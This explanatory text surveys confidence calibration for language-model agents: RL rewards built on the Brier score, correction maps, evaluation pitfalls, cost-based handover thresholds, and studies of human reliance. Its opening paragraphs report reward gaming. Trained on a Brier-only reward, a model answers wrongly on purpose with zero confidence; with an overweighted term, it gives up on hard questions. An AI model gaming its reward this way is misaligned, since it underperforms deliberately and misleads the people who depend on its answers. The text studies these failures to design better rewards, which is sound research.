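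The reward needs the correctness term because, with the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect reward by answering wrongly on purpose with a confidence of 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is zero both when the answer is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with only the Brier score as its reward, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four of their datasets.

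Giving the Brier score too much weight causes a less obvious failure. With double weight, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p, the probability of a correct answer, is below one half. The model then gets a higher reward by giving up on hard questions. In a reading task, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 21.0% to 9.6%, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Accuracy on the easiest questions fell proportionally less, from 62.7% to 53.0%. A weight of 1 or less removes this incentive, and accuracy on the hardest questions was 20.3% with a weight of 1.

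In the main experiment by Damani and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to answer questions from a set of paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary facts. The added reward term reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. On mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Asking the model to analyze its uncertainty without changing the reward reduced the ECE on the question-answering task only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from training with the added term.

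The improvement was smaller on other kinds of question. On six datasets unlike the reading task, the ECE was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 after ordinary training or the original model's 0.40, but confidence was still off by about 20 percentage points on average.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, suggest that reinforcement learning rarely rewards low confidence values because models rarely state them. Before reinforcement learning, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers. After training with the Brier reward, a model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

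Their remedy is to teach the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. For each training question, they collect 50 answers and give each one a target halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the answers are right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. The model then trains on equal numbers of answers for each target value, but imitates the reasoning of only the right ones. This improved ECE and AUROC for all five reward methods they tried.

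*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) instead asks the model for a second value, its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is wrong, high confidence in the reasoning adds to the penalty, and if the answer is right, the penalty depends on the gap between the two values. The better calibration outside the training tasks comes from the penalty on wrong answers, which alone gave an ECE of 0.15 with Qwen2.5, compared with 0.16 for the full method and 0.20 for the plain Brier reward.

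The table gives the ECE and then the AUROC. The rows from different studies aren't directly comparable, because their test questions differ:

| Study | Reward | On tasks like the training tasks | On other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, reading | Correctness only | 0.37, 0.50 | 0.46, 0.50 |
| | With the Brier score | 0.03, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.68 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Correctness only | 0.32, 0.73 | 0.52, 0.64 |
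| | With the Brier score | 0.14, 0.82 | 0.31, 0.69 |
| | The same, after practice with the whole scale | 0.09, 0.86 | 0.18, 0.71 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Correctness only | 0.32, 0.66 | 0.48, 0.55 |
| | With the Brier score | 0.16, 0.76 | 0.22, 0.66 |
| | With confidence in the reasoning as well | 0.15, 0.83 | 0.17, 0.69 |

Unlike a map, this training can improve discrimination, and AUROC rose in every study. (Wang, Luo and colleagues write that it did not rise during training with the Brier reward, but their test results show an increase from 0.72 for the original model to 0.82.) Even the best methods had an average ECE of about 0.15 or more on unfamiliar tasks, so a builder will probably also want to fit a map to the trained model's values.

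The loss of accuracy varies. In theory there need not be any, since the best possible model under this reward is also the most accurate. But *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that while a model is overconfident, the changes that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration, at least if more confident answers tend to be better. Lee and Lee found that the Brier reward lowered a Llama model's accuracy on mathematics from 59.5% to 52.1%, compared with training for correctness alone. Their method reached 56.7%.

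*ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model without reinforcement learning. It applies the Brier score to the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible confidence token, and trains the model to lower that score. A Brier-based reward can also train an agent to forecast the outcome of a whole task, as in the ALFWorld experiments.

### When a correction goes stale

Every correction is specific to the cases and the model that produced its calibration data. Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict whether their model's answers were right. Its ECE was 0.07 on the reading task and 0.24 on the six other datasets. In a similar test by Lee and Lee, an estimator's AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.51 on new kinds of task, while its ECE rose only from 0.21 to 0.24. Someone tracking only the ECE would hardly have noticed that the estimator was now barely better than chance.

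A simple map can become inaccurate even if the questions look the same. Suppose 80% of the bank's applicants repaid when the builder fitted the map, and a recession lowers this to 60%. The odds of repayment fall from 4 to 1.5, so they are multiplied by 0.375. If the raw values still separate good applicants from bad ones as they did before, the same multiplier applies to every applicant's odds. A corrected value of 0.8 should now be 0.6, and one of 0.95 should be 0.88. The builder can fix this by changing only the offset B in a Platt map, which takes far fewer recent outcomes than fitting a new isotonic map.

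A correction fitted to one model can introduce errors when that model is replaced. If the old model was right 60% of the time when it stated 0.9, the correction changes 0.9 to 0.6. If the new model is right 90% of the time when it states 0.9, the same correction will make it appear far less reliable than it is. New instructions or tools can have the same effect, so the builder should store the raw value and the agent's version with every output. These records are needed to fit a new correction.

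Fresh outcomes may also arrive slowly, as they do for loans, or come from unrepresentative cases. After deployment, the agent in *Calibrate-Then-Act* would only find out whether its memory was right on questions it chose to answer from memory, and it would mostly choose those where its corrected confidence was high. To keep the map up to date for low confidence values, the builder has to make the agent answer some of the other questions from memory too, and accept that many of those answers will be wrong.

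## Testing whether the value tracks correctness

A corrected confidence value fits the cases that the builder used to correct it, so the builder has to test it on other cases. The scores need only the confidence value for each case and whether the output was right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that most benchmarks already provide both, so developers who publish accuracy could add a calibration column. It is harder to choose the cases, judge the outputs and find a fair standard of comparison.

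### A procedure for a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer at the bank has to decide whether staff can rely on the assistant's confidence values. The reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the target event.** Write down what counts as success, who decides and when. If the assistant cancels a customer's standing payments but leaves the account open, does that count as a failure?
2. **Set cases aside.** Use requests that played no part in training the agent, writing its instructions or fitting the correction.
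3. **Record every run.** Save the raw and corrected values, the outcome, the type of request, the step number and the output length, and keep the runs that crashed.
4. **Look at the values.** Count how often the agent gives each one.
5. **Score them.** Report ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together, with the numbers of right and wrong outputs.
6. **Score simple baselines on the same cases.** Use a constant, the step number and the output length.
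7. **Split the results** by difficulty, type of request and length of task.
8. **Add margins of error** to every score and every difference.

The best constant confidence value is the average success rate, p, which has a Brier score of p(1 − p). If the assistant completes 80% of requests, its confidence values need a Brier score below 0.16 to do better than that constant.

The step number and the output length can be harder baselines to beat, because failed runs tend to be longer. The reviewer builds each baseline by fitting a logistic regression to runs with known outcomes, using only the step number or the output length so far. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports a live ALFWorld test in which the step number alone matched or beat every trained agent's confidence over whole runs. Over the first three steps, the step number's AUROC was only about 0.50.

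The strictest split compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and the same step, so neither task difficulty nor run length can raise the AUROC. It also leaves much less data. In that test, the untrained agent had both a successful and a failed attempt at only 20 tasks, so the 95% interval for its early AUROC on those tasks ran from 0.515 to 0.696.

A result may also not hold for easier or harder tasks. King and colleagues tested only SWE-Bench problems that annotators expected to take more than 15 minutes, because confidence is less informative when agents nearly always succeed. This makes sense for comparing methods, but a bank whose customers mostly make easy requests would see a different success rate and probably a different calibration error.

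### How many cases are needed

If the true success rate in a group is p, the rate observed in n independent cases has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the true rate of correct cases in a group is 0.8, the standard error of the observed rate is 0.08 for 25 cases and 0.02 for 400. The observed rate usually lies within two standard errors of the true one, so it could easily be 0.65 or 0.95 in a group of 25, but will normally be between 0.76 and 0.84 in a group of 400. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. A reviewer who wants a standard error of 0.02 in each of ten groups needs about 4,000 cases, and another 4,000 for each additional type of request tested separately.

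Small groups also push ECE up, because it averages the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction. If an agent is perfectly calibrated and the true rates are near 0.8, groups of 25 will still show an average gap of about 0.06, and groups of 400 about 0.016. An ECE of 0.06 from 250 cases in groups of 25 is therefore not evidence of miscalibration. The reviewer can estimate the ECE expected from chance alone by simulating the test many times. Each simulation keeps the agent's confidence values, draws a random success or failure for each case using its confidence value as the probability of success, and computes the ECE.

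The precision of an AUROC estimate usually depends most on the number of wrong outputs. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.70 from 200 right and 20 wrong outputs has a standard error of about 0.054. Doubling the right outputs lowers it only to 0.051, while doubling the wrong ones lowers it to 0.041.

These calculations assume independent cases, but a run of 50 steps supplies 50 confidence values and only one outcome, so its steps can't count as 50 cases. The usual solution is the bootstrap, which draws whole tasks at random, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, then recomputes the score. This is repeated thousands of times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the scores is the margin of error. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* resampled single steps in its tests on recorded runs, and acknowledges that this understated the uncertainty.

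If the test includes a fitted correction, the reviewer should also refit it in every repetition. Lin and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.028 for a corrected value. The interval ran from 0.018 to 0.076 when they kept the correction fixed, and from 0.017 to 0.133 when they refitted it each time.

### How the grouping changes ECE

Suppose an agent gives half of its outputs a value of 0.85 and is right on 95% of them. It gives the other half 0.95 and is right on 85%. With ten groups of equal width, the two values fall into different groups, each with a gap of 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10. With five groups, both values fall into the group from 0.8 to 1, where the average value and the accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is 0. The AUROC is 0.36 either way, because the agent is more confident when it is wrong. A second agent that was overconfident by 0.05 everywhere would have a lower ECE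 than the first with ten groups and a higher one with five.

King and colleagues saw a small reversal of this kind on SWE-Bench Verified. With ten groups of equal width, their claim-based method had an ECE of 0.08 and token probabilities from a second model had 0.09. With five groups, the figures were 0.08 and 0.07. The number of groups mattered more on SkillsBench, where they had only 219 runs. Going from 5 to 20 groups raised the ECE from 0.10 to 0.13 for the claim-based method and from 0.11 to 0.17 for the token probabilities. On the 975 runs of EnterpriseOps-Gym, neither method's ECE changed by more than 0.01.

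The ranking of the methods can also stay the same when the grouping rule changes. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compared the published confidence values of a decision model called Laya with two corrections, temperature scaling and isotonic regression. The ECE of the published values rose from 0.133 with 5 groups to 0.156 with 20, but under all five grouping rules temperature scaling ranked first, isotonic regression second and the published values last. A reviewer who repeats the calculation with several rules can report whether the ranking holds, which is more useful than defending one rule.

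Putting the same number of cases in each group avoids nearly empty groups. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) prefers this method because few predictions on a four-way multiple-choice test have a confidence below 0.25, which leaves the lowest equal-width groups empty or unreliable. Its rule for the number of groups gives 11 for 1,000 cases. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias of a closely related measure, which squares the gaps, becomes negligible only if there are few groups relative to the number of cases. It cites a proposal to make the number of groups proportional to the cube root of the number of cases, which suggests about 10 groups for 1,000 cases.

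Neither kind of group works well if the agent keeps repeating a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six language models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on knowledge, mathematics and misconception questions. Each model's three most common values covered 78–92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, on 42% of the questions, and was right on 85% of those. When so many answers share a value, moving one boundary slightly can shift a large share of them into another group, and groups of equal size have to divide identical values arbitrarily. Reporting the accuracy for each common value is clearer, as Dai and Wang do for the most common one. They also found that a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than the 0 to 100 scale for every model they tested.

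*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low expected calibration error (ECE). An agent that is right 97% of the time and always states 0.99 has an ECE of only 0.02, but because its confidence never varies, it can't help anyone find the 3% of cases that are wrong.

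### Wrong and missing labels

Mistakes in the labels change the scores even if they are random. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong. A group with a true success rate of 0.9 will then have a measured rate of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so a perfectly calibrated agent will appear overconfident by 0.04. A group with a true rate of 0.1 will have a measured rate of 0.14, so the agent will appear underconfident there. Random mistakes also pull AUROC toward 0.5.

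Systematic mistakes in the labels do more damage because they can favor one method over another. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) examined ROUGE-L, an automatic score for how closely a response's wording matches a reference answer. ROUGE-L favors short responses. Short responses also have a higher total probability, so a confidence value based on total probability can agree with ROUGE-L labels just because both favor short responses. Baselines that used only response length did well when the labels came from ROUGE-L or similar measures, but came last when a language model judged the responses.

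A reviewer can test how much the result depends on doubtful labels by recalculating it without them. The labels in the Laya study came from a language model, and a second model agreed with 1,028 of the 1,065. On those 1,028 cases, the ECE was 0.138 before correction and 0.070 afterwards, compared with 0.143 and 0.073 on all 1,065. The conclusion therefore didn't depend on the disputed labels. Two models can still make the same mistake, so people should check a sample of the labels.

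Missing outcomes need similar care. King and colleagues left out runs that crashed or were too long for the model that estimated confidence. On SkillsBench, this reduced 243 planned runs to 219, of which about 107 succeeded (49%). The success rate across all planned runs would be 44% if the 24 missing runs all failed and 54% if they all succeeded. A gap of less than about 0.05 between average confidence and the success rate could therefore come entirely from the missing runs. SkillsBench also gives partial credit, which King and colleagues counted as failure. A rule that counted some partial credit as success would have given a higher success rate for the same confidence values.

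Outcomes are also missing when the agent stops because its confidence is low. Lin and colleagues recommend turning off such controls during the test or correcting for the selection bias they cause.

### Testing the value during a run

For a task with many steps, the reviewer has to test the values the agent gives along the way, because someone may act on any of them. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed, and compared each value with the final outcome. A successful run with values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 supplies the pairs (0.5, success), (0.7, success) and (0.9, success). They call the ordinary ECE of all such pairs the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE).

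TC-ECE pools the steps, so underconfidence early in a run can cancel overconfidence later. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the ECE and the signed gap for each step. The signed gap is the average stated value minus the success rate of the runs that reached that step, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

They tested four models on three tasks. In the first, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions by searching for articles, with at most six steps per question. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered the same questions. In the second, Qwen2.5-32B answered the chains of unrelated questions that showed how multiplying confidence values can fail. In the third, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did household chores in ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps per run. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 runs, averaging 33.5 steps, and succeeded in 51% of them. Llama-3.1-8B made 416 usable runs, averaging 38.3 steps, and succeeded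 in 32%.

Each cell below gives the TC-ECE, then the Brier score, then the AUROC:

| Confidence value | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.125, 0.251, 0.591 | 0.209, 0.300, 0.533 | 0.650, 0.595, 0.293 |
| The same, after isotonic correction | 0.028, 0.229, 0.588 | 0.008, 0.196, 0.549 | below 0.001, 0.098, 0.498 |
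| Product of the step values so far | 0.084, 0.226, 0.630 | 0.193, 0.221, 0.732 | 0.093, 0.109, 0.662 |
| Step number only | 0.046, 0.228, 0.562 | 0.021, 0.168, 0.755 | 0.009, 0.089, 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number predicted success better than the stated chance of success on all three scores for both models, and the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The step number reflects difficulty because easy chores end early and hard ones use up the available steps. The easiest type took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. Llama's stated values ranked runs worse than chance, since they tended to be higher in runs that failed.

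The HotpotQA results were mixed. Qwen2.5-32B's stated values ranked runs slightly better than the step number did and were less accurate as probabilities, but neither difference was significant after the adjustment. Their Brier score was 0.251, worse than the 0.234 that a constant prediction would have scored. Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs were so short and uniform that the step number had an AUROC of only 0.495. Its stated values ranked runs significantly better than that, but their TC-ECE was 0.248, twice as high as for the weaker Qwen model. Whether stated confidence adds anything to the step number depends on the task and the model, so a builder has to measure it for each agent.

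The step-number baseline should not include the total length of the run, which nobody knows until the run ends. On HotpotQA, 77% of the runs that took three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. When Lin and colleagues gave the baseline the total length, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645.

### Overconfidence late in a run

The pooled TC-ECE of 0.125 for Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA conceals two larger errors in opposite directions:

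| Step | Success rate | Average stated value | Signed gap | Gap after isotonic correction | Runs that reached the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.657 | 0.490 | −0.166 | −0.072 | 300 |
| 2 | 0.659 | 0.634 | −0.025 | −0.027 | 299 |
| 3 | 0.680 | 0.842 | +0.163 | +0.014 | 256 |
| 4 | 0.345 | 0.624 | +0.278 | +0.263 | 55 |
| 5 | 0.276 | 0.559 | +0.283 | +0.316 | 29 |
| 6 | 0.133 | 0.453 | +0.320 | +0.414 | 15 |

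The agent's confidence fell after step 3, but its success rate fell much further. The isotonic map reduced the TC-ECE to 0.028, which looks almost perfect, but it barely changed the gap at step 4 and widened the gaps at steps 5 and 6. Most of the values came from the first three steps, so the map mostly corrected those. An obvious remedy would be to give the correction the step number as a second input, but none of the five methods compared used both the confidence value and the step number.

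The other models were also more overconfident late in their runs. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's gap rose from −0.117 over the first ten steps to +0.420 over the last ten, and Llama's rose from +0.301 to +0.832. On HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap rose from +0.245 to +0.608, although the second figure comes from only 13 late values. A late warning matters most when the agent is about to give up or do something irreversible, but these agents' confidence values were least accurate late in the run.

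A reviewer can't assume that all of an agent's confidence values err in the same direction. In ALFWorld, the same agents' stated confidence in each action was too low throughout. Late in the runs, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in its actions was too low by 0.311, while its forecast for the whole task was too high by 0.420.

The signed gap showed the pattern more reliably than the ECE of the worst step. On HotpotQA, that ECE was 2.3 times the pooled figure. When Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated agent with the same numbers of runs at each step, the median ratio was still 2.2, because small groups have a high ECE by chance. They also excluded steps with fewer than 30 values from this comparison, which removed steps 5 and 6, where the gaps were largest. They recommend reporting the signed gap even for such small groups, alongside the number of runs.

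Llama's corrected values show why no single score is enough. Isotonic regression changed the backward values to almost the same number for every step, about 0.11. These values had the best TC-ECE in the table, practically zero, but their Brier score was exactly the same as a constant value would get.

More labelled runs did not solve that problem on HotpotQA. With 25 labelled runs, the correction and the step-number baseline each had a lower TC-ECE than the raw values in about three quarters of the repetitions, and with 200 they almost always did. But the step number's AUROC stayed near 0.56, and the correction ranked runs no better than the raw values did.

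Lin and colleagues present these experiments as a demonstration of the test and make no general claims about agents. Two thirds of Qwen2.5-32B's HotpotQA runs had exactly three steps. The long runs came from one simulated environment and two fairly small models, and the frontier model did only the short task. Models and settings differed between tasks, so the task alone may not explain the differences in results. They discarded 96 of Llama's 512 ALFWorld runs because of a time limit on the planning program, which may have removed some of the harder situations. They did not test trained methods such as Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which might do better than stated confidence.

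### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Values bunched near 1 | The model states a habitual number, such as 95 or 100, for most outputs | Compute the accuracy for each common value |
| Low ECE with an AUROC near 0.5 | The values stay close to the average success rate, sometimes because a correction has merged them | Compare the Brier score with p(1 − p) |
| AUROC well below 0.5 | The agent is more confident when it is wrong, or someone has reversed the labels | Read the most confident failures |
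| Good pooled results with bad late steps | Early underconfidence cancels late overconfidence, and few runs reach the late steps | List the signed gap and the number of runs for each step |
| Good AUROC over whole runs that disappears in the first few steps | The value mostly tracks how long the run has lasted | Compare with the step number alone |
| ECE that changes a lot with the number of groups | There are too few cases, or a few values cover most of them | Simulate a perfectly calibrated agent with the same values |
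| Good results that vanish on new data | The correction or probe relies on features of the old cases, the success rate has changed, or test cases leaked into the fitting | Compare success rates, look for shared cases and test on a later period |

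## Acting on the value and showing it to people

A bank can let software act on a confidence value, for example by blocking every transfer whose value is too low, or it can show the value to an employee, who then decides. The software needs a threshold, which the bank can calculate from its costs.

### Setting a threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong transfer costs the bank 100, a right one costs nothing, and handing the request to an employee costs 5. If the assistant's chance of being right is p, acting costs 100 × (1 − p) on average. This is less than 5 only when p is above 0.95, so the assistant should act above 0.95 and hand over below it. In general, the assistant should act if

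$$p > 1 - \frac{\text{cost of handing over}}{\text{cost of a wrong action}}.$$

Lin and colleagues trace this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. The threshold depends only on the costs, so it stays the same when the bank changes the agent. If a wrong action costs only 10, the threshold falls to 0.5, and if it costs less than 5, the assistant should always act.

The rule works only if the values are calibrated near the threshold. Suppose the assistant states 0.96 for a group of transfers but is right on only 85% of them. The rule lets it act, which costs the bank an average of 15 per transfer, when handing over would have cost 5. Underconfidence also costs money. If the assistant states 0.90 but is right 99% of the time, the bank pays 5 to hand over each transfer when letting the assistant act would have cost an average of 1.

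Other calibration errors don't change the decision. If the assistant states 0.6 and is right 80% of the time, it should hand over either way, although ECE counts this as a gap of 0.2. A builder who knows the costs should therefore check the values near the threshold first. Estimating a success rate of about 0.95 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 475 cases.

The calculation also assumes the employee never makes a mistake. If the employee gets 10% of these requests wrong, handing over costs 5 + 0.10 × 100 = 15, and the threshold falls to 0.85. Lin and colleagues describe a method called learning to defer, in which the agent hands over only when its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. A request with very low confidence may not be worth handing over if the expert would find it just as hard.

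### Why equal risk can call for different responses

Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be. Suppose the assistant has a 10% chance of making either mistake, and the wrong file costs $1 to fix while the wrong email costs $100. An employee can check either action beforehand for $5 and will catch any mistake. Checking the file saves $0.10 on average, for a net loss of $4.90. Checking the email saves $10 on average, for a net gain of $5. Checking after the email is sent still costs $5 but can't prevent the damage.

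This net gain is called the intervention advantage. For an intervention i and the record h of the task so far, it is

$$A_i(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid i, h] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h],$$

where U is the value of the outcome minus all costs. The confidence value helps to estimate only the second term, because it describes what will happen if the agent continues. It doesn't show whether stepping in would help.

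Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, illustrate the problem with two runs that both have a 0.82 risk of failure. An expert can rescue one but not the other. At the bank, the assistant might be failing to find an account because it has misspelled the customer's name, which an employee would notice at once. In another run, the account might be under a legal hold that an employee can't lift either. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and stopping 0, and handing over costs 0.05. The employee succeeds 90% of the time in the first case and 18% in the second, no more often than the assistant. The expected values are:

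| Problem | Continue | Hand over | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled name | −0.64 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Legal hold | −0.64 | −0.69 | 0 |

The assistant should hand over the first request and stop work on the second. Both have the same risk of failure, so no threshold on that risk can separate them.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues measured how often this happens in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores. They replayed runs up to a chosen step, then separately tried continuing, handing over to an expert program, and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%.

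They then compared rules by their regret, which is the average value lost by not choosing the best option. A rule based on predicted failure had a regret of 0.513. Training the same kind of model to predict the value of handing over reduced this to 0.094. Recalibrating a confidence score with Platt scaling cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but its regret stayed at 0.318. They had chosen the thresholds by testing which ones worked best, so changing the scale of the score only moved the thresholds. A bank that calculates its threshold from costs still needs calibrated values.

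In a live test on 300 new chores, GPT-5.4 took over whenever a rule triggered a handover. The rule based on predicted failure handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the results of each option handed over 35%, and 45% succeeded. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate. But the scoring penalized failures heavily, and the best controller scored only 0.03 more than quitting every task at the start would have. The offline gains were also small on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer.

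Interrupting an agent can also do harm. Suppose an interruption rescues 10% of the runs that would have failed and ruins 5% of those that would have succeeded. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time would gain 8 points and lose 1, for a net gain of 7. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would gain 1 point and lose 4.5, for a net loss of 3.5. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports this pattern in real agents. Interruptions made agents that usually succeeded worse, sometimes drastically, and improved the success rate of agents that usually failed by at most about 1 to 3 points. A small pilot that estimated how often interruptions rescue and ruin runs was able to predict correctly which agents would benefit, so a builder can run one before switching on automatic interruption.

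### Showing people the model's confidence

An agent can use its own confidence value to decide, for example, whether to look something up, as in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. When a person makes the decision, the value is useful only if it changes what that person does. In their 2020 income experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested whether the value would lead people to rely on a model more when it was likely to be right and less when it was not (trust calibration), and whether this would make the final decisions more accurate.

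Seventy-two people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Next to each fact, they saw how many people out of ten with the same characteristic earned that much. After 20 practice cases, each participant completed 40 more. For each one, they made a prediction, saw some information from the model, chose whether to use their own prediction or the model's, and then learned the right answer. They gained 5 cents for each correct final prediction and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

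The experiment varied three things, which gave eight conditions with nine people in each:

- Participants either saw the model's confidence or did not.
- They either saw the model's prediction or had to decide whether to delegate without seeing it.
- The model either used all eight facts or lacked marital status, and participants knew when it did.

The main measure of reliance was how often participants switched to the model's prediction when it differed from their own, or how often they delegated the decision to the model when they couldn't see its prediction. Without confidence values, they relied on the model about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Showing the values increased reliance considerably when confidence was above 80%, but made little difference when it was between 50% and 80%.

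Showing the confidence affected when people relied on the model, and the effect varied with the confidence level (interaction F(4,256) = 15.8, p < 0.001). The pattern was the same when participants couldn't see the prediction. Knowing that the model lacked marital status made no significant difference to reliance, which was reasonable because the two models were almost equally accurate (83% and 84% in testing).

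However, the final decisions did not become significantly more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time on average, and the model 75%. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggest accuracy did not improve because people and the model found the same cases hard. When the model was confident, participants usually agreed with it already, so relying on it more changed few decisions. When the model was unsure, participants were unsure too, and their own predictions were no better.

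On average, participants were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, so low confidence was a good reason to doubt the model but not to prefer their own prediction. As with the bank's employee, handing doubtful cases to a person improves accuracy only if the person does better on them than the agent.

### Charts of the model's reasons

The second experiment tested whether an explanation could serve the same purpose as a confidence value. Nine new participants saw a bar chart of how much each fact pushed the model toward predicting a high or low income. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy compared them with two groups from the first experiment, one that had seen confidence values and one that had seen only predictions.

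Participants who saw the charts switched to the model's prediction about as often as those who saw only predictions (p = 0.66), regardless of the model's confidence. Those who saw confidence values switched more often than either group. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, though it was slightly lower with the charts.

A reader could work out the model's confidence by adding up the bars, since a total near zero means the model is unsure. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy think people without training in machine learning may instead have checked whether the longest bars made sense. In two of their examples, marital status was the main reason for predicting a high income, which sounds sensible even when the model is unsure.

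Each condition had only nine people. A comparison of two groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large, so the second experiment could easily have missed a useful effect of the charts. It also recruited its participants separately instead of assigning people to all three groups at random. The main result of the first experiment is more reliable because it compares 36 people who saw confidence values with 36 who didn't, but it could still have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. None of the participants were experts at predicting incomes.

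Later studies with more people also give little reason to expect explanations to help much. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but the type of explanation made no significant difference. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that seeing an AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation made participants more confident but not more accurate (48.8%). Even with help, their accuracy was far below the roughly 76% they had been told the AI achieved in the past.

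Longer explanations may make people more confident in a language model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes this result from experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, confidence was a poor predictor of when people switched answers, but its effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation.

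### When two judgments are better than one

If shared mistakes explain why accuracy did not rise, confidence values should be more useful when a person and an AI make different mistakes. *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that came close to this situation. Participants drove two simulated robots through a doorway and judged which one responded to the controls with less delay. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence on a four-point scale, and could change their answer. The study recruited 100 people and analyzed the results of 80.

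In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right 70% of the time, and the task's difficulty adjusted to keep people's accuracy at around 70% too. The AI's confidence came from ratings that other people had given in the same task, so its mistakes were probably largely unrelated to those of the person it advised. They compared what they call a well-calibrated AI with a poorly calibrated one, but defined the two by AUROC (at least 0.65 and at most 0.55, respectively), so the experiment tested discrimination rather than calibration.

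Better discrimination helped people choose which answers to change. With the AI that discriminated better, 43% of their changes corrected a mistake and 11% replaced a right answer with a wrong one. With the other AI, the figures were 28% and 26%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a simple rule that always takes the answer of whichever party is more confident. It was right 74.95% of the time with the better AI and 70.47% with the worse one. The second figure is about what either party could achieve alone, so confidence that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones added almost nothing. (The paper also gives 64.28% for the rule with the better AI, possibly counting only cases where the person and the AI disagreed. By that measure, people who made the final choice themselves were right 60.24% of the time.)

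The rule beat people's own choices, so a bank might do better to let software settle such disagreements. But the rule also depends on the person's confidence, which may be badly calibrated.

### People's own confidence

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, studied this problem with the same kind of income prediction. In their first study, 50 people saw the AI's confidence and 44 did not. Seeing it did not significantly improve people's accuracy. People who saw it followed wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often. Those whose confidence in their own predictions was badly calibrated tended to make both kinds of mistake more often.

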